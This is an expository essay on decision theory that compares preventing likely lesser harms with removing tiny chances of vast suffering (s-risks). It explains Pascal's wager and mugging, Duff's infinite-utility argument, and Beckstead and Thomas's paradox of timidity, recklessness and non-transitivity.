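# Tiny Chances of Severe Harm against Likely Lesser Harms: Duff, Beckstead and Thomas, and the Case of S-Risks

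## The choice, and the ideas needed to state it

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of an act are uncertain. One hard case is choosing between preventing a harm that will probably happen and preventing a far worse harm that almost certainly will not. Suppose someone can perform only one of two acts. Act A prevents 1,000 years of severe suffering that would otherwise occur with probability 0.9. Act B removes a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁵ years (a million billion) of equally severe suffering. Those years can be spread across many beings, such as ten trillion who each suffer for a century.

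A common way to compare the acts is to multiply each harm by its probability. Act A then averts 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 years of suffering on average. Act B averts one billionth of 10¹⁵ years, or 1,000,000 years, so it is more than a thousand times better by this measure. Yet B will almost certainly change nothing, because the vast harm had only a one in a billion chance of happening. There is also a 90% chance that choosing B allows 1,000 years of suffering that A would have prevented.

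Philosophers disagree about cases like this. Some accept that B is right. Others hold that a chance as small as one in a billion should count for nothing, or that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, and either view can lead to choosing A. The disagreement matters for efforts to prevent s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, because a critic may object that such catastrophes are too improbable to take priority over harms that are already likely.

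### Probability, prospect, payoff and expected value

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is. In most cases that matter here, it expresses how strongly the evidence supports a belief, since nobody can count how often an unprecedented catastrophe has occurred. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) often speak of "chance" for convenience, but they too lean towards the view that the relevant probabilities are epistemic, meaning that they depend on what the chooser has reason to believe. The one-in-a-billion probability in the opening case is given as part of the set-up, but in real life somebody has to estimate it.

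A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. A payoff is the amount of a good or a harm in an outcome, relative to a fixed baseline. In the opening case the baseline is a future in which neither harm occurs, so the likely harm is a prospect with a 0.9 probability of 1,000 years of suffering and a 0.1 probability of none. Beckstead and Thomas mainly discuss prospects of this simple form, which give a payoff *x* with probability *p* and the baseline otherwise.

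The expected value of a prospect is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, a game costs one dollar to play and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads. The player gains two dollars on heads and loses one on tails, so the expected value of playing is (½ × 2) + (½ × −1) = 50 cents. Not playing has an expected value of zero, so someone who cares only about expected money should play. If the prize falls to two dollars, the expected value of playing is also zero, and the player may do either.

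An expected value is an average over many imagined repetitions of the same choice, and it need not be a possible result of any one of them. No toss of the coin pays the expected 50 cents, and act B averts either 10¹⁵ years of suffering or none, never the expected million. The person in the opening case chooses only once. Expected value theory nonetheless ranks every prospect by its expected value, including prospects that nobody will ever face twice. Beckstead and Thomas describe the theory as the most common normative model for simple prospects, meaning the most common account of how people ought to rank them.

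To apply the theory to suffering, one must also decide how bad a given number of years is. The opening case treats every further year as exactly as bad as the first, so that twice the years are twice the harm. Given that assumption, the comparison has a simple form. If the likely harm has size *h* and probability *p*, and the unlikely one has size *H* and probability *q*, then removing the unlikely harm is the better act whenever

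*q* × *H* > *p* × *h*

With the numbers above, B is the better choice once the vast harm exceeds 900 billion years. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, that threshold would be a thousand times higher. A large enough harm can make up for any probability above zero, however small. People who find the choice of B absurd are usually objecting to this feature of the calculation, so different figures would not satisfy them.

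### Which prospect is left

Neither act makes the future safe, because A leaves the tiny chance of the vast harm in place and B leaves the likely, lesser harm.

| Act chosen | Harm left in place | Probability of that harm | Probability that neither harm occurs | Expected years of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁵ years | 0.000000001 | 0.999999999 | 1,000,000 |
| B | 1,000 years | 0.9 | 0.1 | 900 |

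The question is therefore which of the two remaining prospects is worse. After act A there will almost certainly be no suffering at all, whereas after act B there probably will be some. But the worst possible outcome of A is a trillion times worse than the worst possible outcome of B. Someone who prefers A accepts that possibility because it is so unlikely.

The second description also shows why the complaint that B almost certainly changes nothing is incomplete. The complaint is true, and it may matter to a person who wants to make a difference. But most insurance and many safety measures also usually turn out to have been unnecessary, and a person can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The opening case is unusual because the probability is so small, and the dispute is about whether any probability is small enough to change the verdict.

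### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The oldest well-known argument of this kind is about a reward. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued in the notes later published as the *Pensées* that a person who cannot tell whether God exists should still wager that God does. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, takes "wagering for God" to mean a lasting way of life that fosters belief. If God exists, this way of life brings salvation, which has infinite utility (utility is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome). Every other outcome has finite utility. Let *p* be the probability that God exists. Wagering for God then has an expected utility of *p* × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is infinite for any *p* above zero, while wagering against God has a finite expected utility. Pascal therefore did not need to show that God's existence was likely.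 Some readers also find an infinite harm, damnation, in the argument, though Hájek takes Pascal to have given that outcome a finite value.

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment that uses finite stakes to test whether the strange result depends on infinity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, introduced the name in 2007 and considered in *Pascal's Mugging* whether "finite forms of Pascal's Wager" could dominate a reasoner's decisions. In the version that LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* quotes, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is more than seven trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 3↑↑3 threes. Since a few symbols are enough to name such a number, the stranger can raise the stakes much faster than the threat loses plausibility.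 Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger with no weapon asks Pascal for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day, and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 expected happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so Pascal, who maximises expected utility, hands over the wallet.

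One can answer the wager by rejecting infinite utilities, or by denying that ordinary arithmetic applies to them. Neither reply works against Bostrom's mugger, who insists that his powers are strictly finite, so ordinary arithmetic applies to his offer as it does to the coin game. The opening case also involves only finite values, but it has no suspicious stranger. One reason to keep the wallet is that a person who promises the impossible is probably lying, and a larger promise is even less credible. In the choice between A and B the probability is fixed, so distrust of the source cannot decide between them.

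### What an s-risk is

"S-risk" is short for "suffering risk". David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts" in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on preventing them. By "significant" they mean significant relative to expected future suffering, and they count only suffering that present or later actions could affect. An event of a given size might therefore no longer qualify if expected future suffering were far greater than people now suppose.

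The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk from the same group, defines them more simply, as severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The two definitions will agree on most of the scenarios people discuss, including space settlement that spreads something like factory farming to other planets, and artificial intelligence that creates suffering minds as a by-product of pursuing another goal.

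An s-risk differs from an existential risk, which Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The event would cause enormous suffering, but it is not an existential catastrophe because humanity's potential remains almost intact.

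Their example also shows why tiny probabilities are such a live issue for this subject. If each of the 10²⁵ unhappy beings suffered severely for just one year, the harm would be ten billion times as large as the one in act B. By expected value, removing even a one-in-ten-billion-trillion chance of it would be about as good as act A. A person who reasons like this hardly needs to ask how likely the event is. That is what makes critics think of Pascal, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* takes up the comparison directly, moving from the wager to the mugging and then to s-risks. (Its mugger offers an infinite sum of money, which loses the main difference between the two stories.)

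The definition of an s-risk specifies a scale of suffering but no probability. Whether efforts to prevent s-risks resemble act B therefore depends on how likely s-risks are. People who work on s-risks deny that the chance is negligible.

### How Duff came to be cited with Beckstead and Thomas

Readers looking for philosophical discussion of this choice in the literature on s-risks may find two works side by side, one by Antony Duff and one by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Duff is not on the opposite side of a debate from Beckstead and Thomas, nor do they all want to ignore very small probabilities, though it would be natural to assume either.

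Duff's "Pascal's Wager and Infinite Utilities", a three-page note published in *Analysis* in 1986, is about infinite rewards. In the passage that Hájek quotes, Duff observes that no course of action guarantees that a person will never come to believe in God, and concludes that every course of action has the same infinite expected value as wagering for God. The argument depends on small probabilities, because even a minute chance of ending up a believer must count in full to produce an infinite expected value.

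The other work began as a chapter of Beckstead's 2013 dissertation at Rutgers University on the importance of shaping the far future. Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, made most of the later revisions and additions. The paper circulated as a working paper in 2021 and appeared in the journal *Noûs* in 2023. Beckstead and Thomas mention Duff only in one footnote, where they reject the idea that all prospects with an infinite payoff are equally good. They trace this idea to Hájek and through him to Duff. They mainly discuss finite payoffs, and argue that anyone with consistent rankings must be either reckless or timid. Being reckless means giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one, while being timid means sometimes refusing any increase in a payoff, however large, that comes with a slight fall in its probability. They find both positions deeply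 unpalatable.

Anthony DiGiovanni cites the two works together in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023). One premise of the guide is that reducing the expected amount of intense suffering should be a top priority for people who want to improve the long-term future. In the eighth footnote, DiGiovanni notes that this means reducing suffering on a sufficiently large scale even if it is highly improbable. On some views in decision theory, DiGiovanni then reports, it is irrational to prefer reducing an arbitrarily small probability of a sufficiently bad outcome to reducing a much more likely but less severe one. The footnote cites Duff (1986), Monton (2019), and Beckstead and Thomas (2021) for these views. On such a view, choosing act B would be irrational once the probability was small enough. DiGiovanni adds that the guide does not argue that s-risks are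 highly probable, but does give reasons why they might not be improbable enough for such views to discount them.

Of the three, only Bradley Monton defends a view of this kind. In "How to avoid maximizing expected utility", he argues for treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas call the common formulation of that idea "fatally flawed", then construct a better version and criticise that too. They also say that their arguments count especially strongly against timidity about harms, which is close to the position the footnote cites them for. On a generous reading, DiGiovanni meant only to point to discussions of such views, which would be a fair reason to cite Beckstead and Thomas. The citation of Duff is harder to defend in this way, because his note is about infinite utility. The reference list in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide shortens the note's title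 to "Pascal's Wager", so the entry does not show this.

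## Duff's argument about Pascal's wager

The reward in Pascal's wager is infinite, so a person need not think it likely in order to pursue it. Duff objects that the same reasoning works for people who ignore Pascal's advice, because they also have some chance of the reward, and any chance is supposed to be enough.

### The wager in modern form

Hájek reconstructs the wager as an argument from three premises:

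1. Rationality requires a person to give God's existence a positive probability.
2. The payoffs are those in the table below.
3. Rationality requires a person to perform the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₂ |
| Wager against God | *f*₁ | *f*₃ |

The conclusion is that rationality requires a person to wager for God. The letters *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ stand for finite utilities, whose sizes do not affect this conclusion. The table has only two rows because Pascal insists that nobody can avoid the choice. Someone who does not take up the religious life has, for the time being, wagered against God.

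Decision theorists can calculate with ∞ by using the extended real numbers, which are the real numbers together with ∞ and −∞. Adding a finite number to ∞ or multiplying ∞ by a positive number gives ∞. Under these rules, wagering for God has infinite expected utility whatever positive probability *p* a person gives to God's existence, and wagering against God has finite expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* point out, this remains true if God helps people to believe, so that wagering is some evidence that God exists. The addition rule also suits Pascal's theology. He wrote that a unit joined to infinity adds nothing to it, and he took salvation to be the best thing possible, which no further pleasure could improve.

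### How every act comes out equal

Duff turns the rule for multiplication against the wager. His argument, which Hájek quotes and develops, goes as follows:

1. No course of action makes it certain that a person will never come to believe in God.
2. For any act, there is therefore some positive probability, *b*, that the person who performs it will end up believing.
3. Pascal's first premise makes *p* positive too, so *p* × *b* is positive.
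4. Belief in a God who exists has an infinite payoff, and *p* × *b* × ∞ = ∞. The finite payoffs in other outcomes cannot change this total.
5. Every act therefore has the same infinite expected value.

Pascal's third premise supports an act only if its expected utility is higher than that of the alternatives. If everything a person might do has the same expected utility, the wager gives no reason to choose the religious life over anything else.

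The simplest illustration is a mixed strategy, which leaves the choice between two acts to a chance device. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and will wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility is ½ × ∞ plus half of a finite number, which is ∞, the same as for wagering outright. If the person instead rolls a fair die and will wager for God only on a six, the first term is ⅙ × ∞, so the total is still infinite. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use a lottery with a million tickets. A person who will wager for God only if ticket number one wins also has an infinite expected utility, although that ticket will almost certainly lose.

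Hájek also gives an example that involves no such plan, in which a person who does not want to think about the wager goes for a beer. There is some chance, say one in a billion, that this person will end up wagering for God anyway, and a billionth of ∞ is ∞. Even someone who practises devil worship to avoid belief might end up believing. The beer example is the closest of these to Duff's argument, which is about what people may come to believe regardless of what they set out to do.

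A committed atheist could answer that there is no chance of conversion. Hájek accepts that the probabilities are those of a particular person, so Duff's first step, as it stands, may not hold for everybody. He therefore adds regularity, a requirement many philosophers endorse, under which a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions. A conversion over a beer may be very unlikely, but it is not a contradiction. Defenders of Pascal have good reason not to reject regularity, since their own first premise would follow from it.

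The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had made a similar point in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Suppose one act gives a 0.99 chance of heaven and another gives a 0.01 chance, and everything else at stake is finite. Neither act is an attempt to evade religion. Jeffrey thought a person would and should strongly prefer the first act. But 0.99 × ∞ and 0.01 × ∞ are both ∞, so the calculation ranks the acts equally.

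That is a serious defect, because the usual justification for maximising expected utility requires that such differences count. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, sets out the conditions from which theorists derive the rule. One is that a person choosing between two gambles on the same pair of prizes should prefer the one with the better chance of the better prize. Jeffrey's example violates it. Infinite utility also violates a continuity condition, which requires that someone who prefers salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing, find some gamble between salvation and nothing exactly as good as the dollar. No gamble qualifies, because any positive chance of salvation is worth infinitely more than the dollar and a zero chance is worth less. So Pascal's second premise undermines the standard case for his third.

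### Whether the wager is invalid

An argument is invalid if its premises could all be true and its conclusion false. Many critics of the wager had rejected a premise but conceded that the argument was valid. Hájek contends that it is invalid, because even if Pascal is right about the probability, the payoffs and the rule for choosing, a person who tosses the coin has done nothing irrational.

One could instead reject the second premise, because the table omits acts such as tossing the coin. Hájek replies that such tables conventionally list only the basic acts and that mixtures of them are implied. There are also too many possible mixtures to list. His diagnosis works well for the coin, but less well for the beer. The table gives a finite payoff to anyone who wagers against God if God exists, but the beer drinker who later converts receives an infinite one, so the table seems to be wrong.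 Hájek allows that the choice of diagnosis may not matter much, since the argument fails either way.

People also can't escape the problem simply by rejecting Pascal's premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes why under the name "Pascal's Revenge". A sceptic might think the premises almost certainly false but give a tiny positive probability to their all being true. If they are true, every act has infinite expected utility. Multiplying that infinity by the tiny probability still gives infinity, so every act ties for the sceptic too.

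Duff wrote that the result might look like "a reductio ad absurdum of the Wager", an argument that the wager leads to absurdity. More specifically, he thought it might suggest that there is "something wrong with trying to capture infinity with probability". Hájek, who quotes both remarks, disagrees with the second and tries to represent the value of salvation in ways that avoid the tie. One way uses the surreal numbers, a system devised by the mathematician John Conway. It contains an infinite number ω for which ω/2 is smaller than ω and ω/6 is smaller still. If salvation is worth ω, letting a coin toss decide whether to wager is worse than wagering outright, and letting a die roll decide is worse still.

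In this system, however, ω + 1 is greater than ω, so something could be better than salvation. Hájek argues that every version of the wager faces this dilemma. If nothing can increase the value of salvation, then halving the chance of it does not reduce the expected value, and the argument is invalid. If halving the chance does reduce the expected value, then salvation falls short of what Pascal promised. *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg 2011) offers a way out that uses another number system with infinite quantities. A less technical response is to give up Pascal's theology. Hájek and Jackson report the view of Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is clearly better than a 0.1 chance, and that this is much more plausible than the claim that nothing could be better than salvation. Giving up the theology seems the right choice for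 anyone interested in decision theory rather than in Pascal.

### Attempts to break the tie

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that people who randomise will still end up wagering for God. Suppose someone decides to believe in God only if a six-sided die lands on one, and rolls a four. They remain an unbeliever with the same choice as before, so if it was rational to roll the first time, it is rational to roll again after each failure. The chance of not rolling a one in 25 rolls is (5/6)²⁵, or about 1%, and it approaches zero as the rolls continue. Monton concludes that since people can foresee this outcome, they may as well believe at once.

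Hájek had anticipated part of this, claiming that after an unlucky toss a person still has an infinite expectation, whatever they do next. Monton replies that a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $50 before the draw and zero once it has lost. That is right about the ticket, and about a plan to roll the die once, but Hájek's claim was about the rest of the person's life, when there are still other ways of coming to believe. If Duff's first step is correct, the unlucky person has lost one route to an infinite payoff but still has infinitely valuable prospects.

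The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the exchange that followed. In 2012 Robertson pointed out that repeated randomising need not lead to belief if the chance of success shrinks fast enough. Let the first die have 4 sides, the second 9, the third 16, and so on through the square numbers. The probability of never rolling a one is then

¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × 24/25 × …

The product is 3/4 after one roll, 2/3 after two, and 5/8 after three. It keeps falling towards 1/2 but never goes below it, so a person who follows this plan for ever has an even chance of remaining an unbeliever.

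Easwaran and Monton replied in the same year that the infinite sequence could fit into a short time if each roll were quick enough. A person unlucky on every roll would then face the choice again. They proved that if a person randomises at uncountably many moments (as many as there are points on a line), with a positive chance of wagering for God at each, the person will wager for God at one of them with probability 1. They conceded that nobody could physically do this, but held that real people should act as an idealised version of themselves would eventually act. It is hard to see why, since a real person can roll a die only finitely many times, and on Pascal's own figures every plan the person can carry out already has the highest possible expected utility.

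The beer example holds whether or not the dice example does. Monton himself accepts that if people have some chance of coming to believe without trying, nothing in his paper gives them a reason to try. He also mentions a plan his reply does not apply to, which is to remain an unbeliever for 50 years and then believe. This plan has infinite expected utility as long as there is some chance of living that long, and there is no failed roll in the meantime to change it.

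A more direct reply is that the chances ought to matter. George Schlesinger proposed in 1994 that when expected values are infinite, a person should choose the act with the highest probability of obtaining the prize. This rule ranks wagering outright above the coin, and the coin above the die. *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012) applies the same reasoning to the beer: if drinking it is less likely than some other act to lead to heaven, the other act is better. Hájek finds the rule plausible but observes that Pascal never appeals to it, so it gives Pascal a new argument and does not show that the old one was valid. The rule also complicates the wager. Hájek and Jackson ask which act maximises the chance of wagering for God, since it might be trying to wager, intending to wager, or something else missing from Pascal's table.

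Schlesinger's proposal can seem arbitrary because it is a rule added just to break ties. Bartha builds it into a general theory by replacing utilities with relative utilities. A relative utility compares how far two outcomes lie above a third, the base-point. Salvation has infinite utility relative to an ordinary pleasure if a person would give up the pleasure for any chance of salvation, however small, even though they would get the base-point if the gamble failed. Relative to salvation, salvation itself scores 1 and every finite outcome scores 0. Wagering for God then scores *p*, the probability that God exists. If *p* is 0.1, wagering outright scores 0.1, tossing the coin 0.05 and rolling the die about 0.017. A beer with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to belief scores one in ten billion. These options no longer tie, and the theory does not require a reward greater than salvation.

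Bartha's theory convincingly answers Jeffrey's example, but it will not convert anyone, because it starts with a person who already prefers any chance of salvation to any worldly prize and shows that these preferences are coherent. Bartha acknowledges this, writing that the challenge for Pascal is to rationalise his own preferences rather than to persuade other people.

Beckstead and Thomas have a shorter reason for rejecting the tie. In the footnote that mentions Duff, they argue that there can be no tie if an infinite payoff is better than a finite one and outcome-outcome dominance holds, which is the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. For example, a sure infinite payoff is never worse than a coin toss that gives the same payoff on heads and a finite one on tails, and it is better if the coin lands tails. Strictly speaking,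 the principle implies only that the sure payoff is at least as good, which is compatible with a tie. The argument needs the slightly stronger principle that an option is better if it is never worse and has some chance of turning out better. Few people would reject that principle here, so the objection is a good one. But it does not by itself show that Pascal's religious life is better than tossing the coin, because if God does not exist and the religious life has drawbacks, someone who tossed the coin and got tails is better off.

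Duff's opponents can restore the ranking of acts by breaking the tie in favor of the act with the higher probability of the infinite prize. But if no finite good can compensate for a lower chance of an infinite one, then a person should accept any finite loss for the slightest increase in that chance. This is a form of what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession.

### Infinite suffering

The same argument works for harms. Suppose that endless torment has a utility of −∞, and that no act guarantees that a person will avoid it. Multiplying −∞ by any positive probability gives −∞, so every act has an expected utility of −∞. In the counterpart of Jeffrey's example, one act leaves a 0.99 chance of endless torment and another leaves a 0.01 chance. The two acts have the same expected utility, although hardly anyone would hesitate to choose the second.

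If a person gives positive probability to both an infinite reward and an infinite harm, the expected utility calculation contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the person then cannot evaluate the available acts. Readers who think that Pascal's God punishes unbelievers forever face this difficulty when they apply Duff's argument, because every act leaves some chance of both heaven and hell.

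The replies also carry over. Under the counterpart of Schlesinger's rule, a person should choose the act with the lowest probability of endless torment. In Bartha's theory, torment can be the base-point, with a score of 0. All finite outcomes then score 1 relative to one another, because a person who would accept no risk of torment for any finite gain treats the differences between them as negligible. An act with a 0.99 chance of torment scores 0.01, and an act with a 0.01 chance scores 0.99.

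None of this favours preventing likely, lesser harms. If some chance of infinite suffering remains whichever act a person chooses in the opening case, A and B both have an expected utility of −∞, even though A averts 900 expected years of suffering. A person who accepts this tie has no more reason to choose A than B, while one who breaks it by probability will choose whichever act reduces the chance of infinite suffering more, even if the difference is minute.

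### Finite harms

The tie disappears once the payoffs are finite, because half the chance of a finite payoff is worth half as much. One of Hájek's own repairs to the wager gives salvation a very large finite utility. Suppose that it is worth 10 billion units and that the probability of God's existence is one in a million. Suppose too that wagering for God is worth nothing if God does not exist, and that wagering against God is worth 10 units either way. The expected utilities are then:

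| Act | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 10,000 |
| Toss the coin | 5,005 |
| Roll the die | 1,675 |
| Wager against God outright | 10 |

A beer with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to belief would have an expected value of barely more than 10. Hájek notes the irony that a large enough finite reward makes wagering for God rationally required, while an infinite reward does not.

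The same is true of the opening case. Act B averts an expected 1,000,000 years of suffering, and an act that only halved the chance of the vast harm would avert 500,000. Tossing a coin to decide between A and B would avert 500,450, the average of the two. These expected values all differ, and Duff's argument gives no reason to doubt the ranking they produce. S-risks as people usually describe them are finite too. Even the 10²⁵ unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example would suffer a finite amount in total if each suffered for a limited time, and a smaller chance of that suffering means a smaller expected harm. Anyone who thinks such a harm is too improbable to matter therefore needs an argument other than Duff's.

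Ignoring small probabilities would block Duff's argument at its second step. Suppose a person treats every probability below one in a million as zero, and thinks there is a 0.1 probability that God exists. The beer drinker's chance of salvation, one in ten billion, now counts as zero, and on the usual convention 0 × ∞ = 0. The expected utility of the beer becomes finite, while that of wagering for God is still infinite, so wagering again beats going for a beer. It still ties with the coin and the die, because their chances of leading to salvation are well above the threshold.

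## Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, for benefits and for harms

Duff's argument needs an infinite reward, but Beckstead and Thomas begin by showing that tiny probabilities lead to a paradox even when all the rewards are finite. Their example uses extra years of happy life, but the same reasoning works for years of suffering, which is the version relevant to the choice between A and B.

### The devil's deals

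God gives a dying person, who will have no afterlife, a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to trade it for a ticket that gives 10 happy years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. The person accepts, and the devil offers 100 happy years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the payoff by 10 and its probability by 0.999, so deal *n* gives 10ⁿ happy years with probability 0.999ⁿ.

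| Deal | Happy years | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 0.997 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

An hour later, the person has made 50,000 trades with the devil. The last ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person dies that night.

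Each trade looked good because it raised the expected number of happy years almost tenfold, and it seems far too timid to turn down ten times as much life because of a 0.1% fall in the chance of getting it. But together the trades turned a certain year of life into almost certain death, which seems reckless, and it is hard to identify the trade where the person went wrong.

The paradox also arises for goods that don't require anyone to live a very long time, so it isn't enough to answer that very long lives become boring and that, beyond some point, ten times as many years are hardly better. In a talk on Beckstead and Thomas's paper, Thomas replaces the tickets with machines that create people with good lives. The first creates 100 people for sure, and each new machine creates ten times as many as the last, with a chance of working that is only a billionth of one per cent lower. It takes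 about 23 trillion trades to bring that chance below one in 10¹⁰⁰, but the result is the same. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper for general readers, Francis uses lives saved instead, and finds it even harder to refuse a trade when other people's lives are at stake.

### Timidity, recklessness and non-transitivity

Beckstead and Thomas's general result is that every theory that ranks prospects as better or worse has at least one of three properties. To define timidity exactly, they use a "standard of closeness", which is a rule for when two positive numbers are close enough that a fall from the higher to the lower is slight. One possible standard is "within 0.1% of each other". They assume only that if one number is close to another, the second is also close to the first, and that each number is close to every number in some interval around it.

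- *Timidity*: however strict the standard of closeness, there are a finite payoff *x* and two close-together positive probabilities, *p* and a slightly lower *q*, for which no finite payoff *y* is large enough to make *x* with probability *p* worse than *y* with probability *q*.
- *Recklessness*: given any finite payoff *x* and any positive probability *p*, some finite payoff *y* is so large that *y* with probability *p* is better than *x* for sure.
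- *Non-transitivity*: in at least one case, a prospect *A* is better than *B*, which is itself better than a third prospect *C*, and yet *A* is no improvement on *C*.

A theory can accept the devil's early trades and still be timid, as long as at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the payoff. A person who cannot compare two neighbouring tickets, however large the second payoff, is also timid, because the ticket they have is then not worse than the new one. Recklessness is more demanding, since it applies to every positive probability. Someone who would give up a year of life for a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough payoff, but never for a one-in-a-billion chance, is not reckless in this sense.

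Whether a theory is timid or reckless also depends on the type of payoff and the baseline. For example, a theory can be timid about years of life for one person and reckless about the number of lives saved.

### Why every theory has one of these properties

Suppose that a theory is not timid. There must then be some standard of closeness under which a large enough increase in the payoff always more than makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Take "within 0.1%" as that standard. The proof goes as follows:

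1. Start with any finite payoff *x* for sure, and choose any positive probability *t*, however small.
2. Since the theory is not timid, there is a finite payoff *x*₁ such that *x*₁ with probability 0.999 is better than *x* for sure.
3. For the same reason, there is a finite payoff *x*₂ such that *x*₂ with probability 0.999² is better than *x*₁ with probability 0.999. The same step works again from there.
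4. The numbers 0.999, 0.999², 0.999³ and so on eventually fall below any positive number. A finite number of steps therefore brings the probability down to *t*, with a smaller last step if necessary.
5. If the ranking is transitive, the last prospect in the chain is better than the first. So *t* chance of some finite payoff is better than *x* for sure.

Because *x* and *t* could have been anything, the theory is reckless. A theory that is neither timid nor reckless must therefore be non-transitive.

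The proof does not assume that people should maximise expected value, or even that numbers can represent how good the payoffs are. At each step, the devil needs only some finite increase that makes the trade attractive, and it can be a hundredfold rather than tenfold if necessary.

### Why a cut-off does not stop the chain

The proof is simple when every step lowers the probability by the same percentage. But the standard of closeness might become stricter near some cut-off, say one in a million, with each trade moving the probability only half of the remaining way there. The devil could then trade for ever without reaching it, much as in Zeno's paradox of the runner.

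Beckstead and Thomas deal with this worry in a footnote. One in a million is a positive number, so the numbers close to it include some interval around it. Once the probability is inside that interval, one slight fall takes it to exactly one in a million and another takes it lower. The same is true of any other cut-off *t* above zero. The range of probabilities from *t* to 1 is compact, which means that a finite number of these intervals is enough to cover it.

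People can refuse to go below the cut-off. Someone who treats every chance under one in a million as zero will accept the devil's first 13,808 trades and reject the next, however large the payoff, because it would lower the chance from just above one in a million to just below. This refusal is timidity by definition, so a cut-off avoids recklessness only by accepting another of the three properties.

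Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, accepts that the chain has to break somewhere and argues that this is less strange than it looks. No single grain of sand makes the difference between a heap and a few grains, yet heaps exist. In the same way, there may be no exact point at which a probability becomes negligible. Barrett would therefore keep the principle that a large enough payoff makes up for a slight fall in probability, but only where both probabilities are clearly not negligible. This explains why no particular trade seems to be the mistake. But Barrett is still defending timidity, because on this view some slight falls in probability outweigh any increase in the payoff.

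### Giving up transitivity

The remaining possibility is that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is not better than the first. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels hold views of this kind about other "spectrum arguments", in which many small steps lead to a conclusion that few people accept. The best-known examples weigh quantity against quality, as when a life becomes much longer and slightly worse at every step, until it is immensely long and barely worth living. The devil's version is more precise because probability has an accepted measure and no natural boundary between high and low.

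A defender of non-transitivity can say that different considerations decide different comparisons. Neighbouring tickets are almost equally likely to work, so the size of the payoff decides between them. Between the last ticket and the first, the near certainty of dying matters far more. This view has the advantage of fitting every intuition in the story. However, if the sure year is also better than the last ticket, each of the 50,001 tickets is worse than some other one, so a person choosing among all of them has no best ticket to pick. Francis asks how the last deal could fail to be better than the first if the deals keep getting better.

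Beckstead and Thomas leave the question of transitivity to Temkin's 2012 book *Rethinking the Good* and the large literature around it. They are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they concede that readers may reasonably become more confident in non-transitivity, because the paper raises new problems for timidity and recklessness and none for this view. So they have shown only that everyone with transitive rankings must be timid or reckless.

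Rejecting transitivity may not be enough to avoid recklessness, because, as Barrett notes, some other arguments for recklessness do not rely on transitivity. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney uses a weaker principle, acyclicity, under which a chain of better and better prospects never ends with one worse than the first. Tarsney shows that we cannot accept acyclicity together with a minimal dominance principle and the claim that any outcome could be better or worse than it is, and still respect all of our intuitions against following tiny probabilities. Someone who rejects transitivity but keeps acyclicity must therefore give up one of the other two principles or some of those intuitions.

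### From a thesis to a journal article

Temkin also supervised Beckstead's thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), in which the devil first appeared. In it, Beckstead argued that what matters most is how humanity develops over millions of years or more. One worry about this claim, which he takes up in the sixth chapter, is that trying to prevent human extinction is such a long shot that it resembles taking the devil's last ticket.

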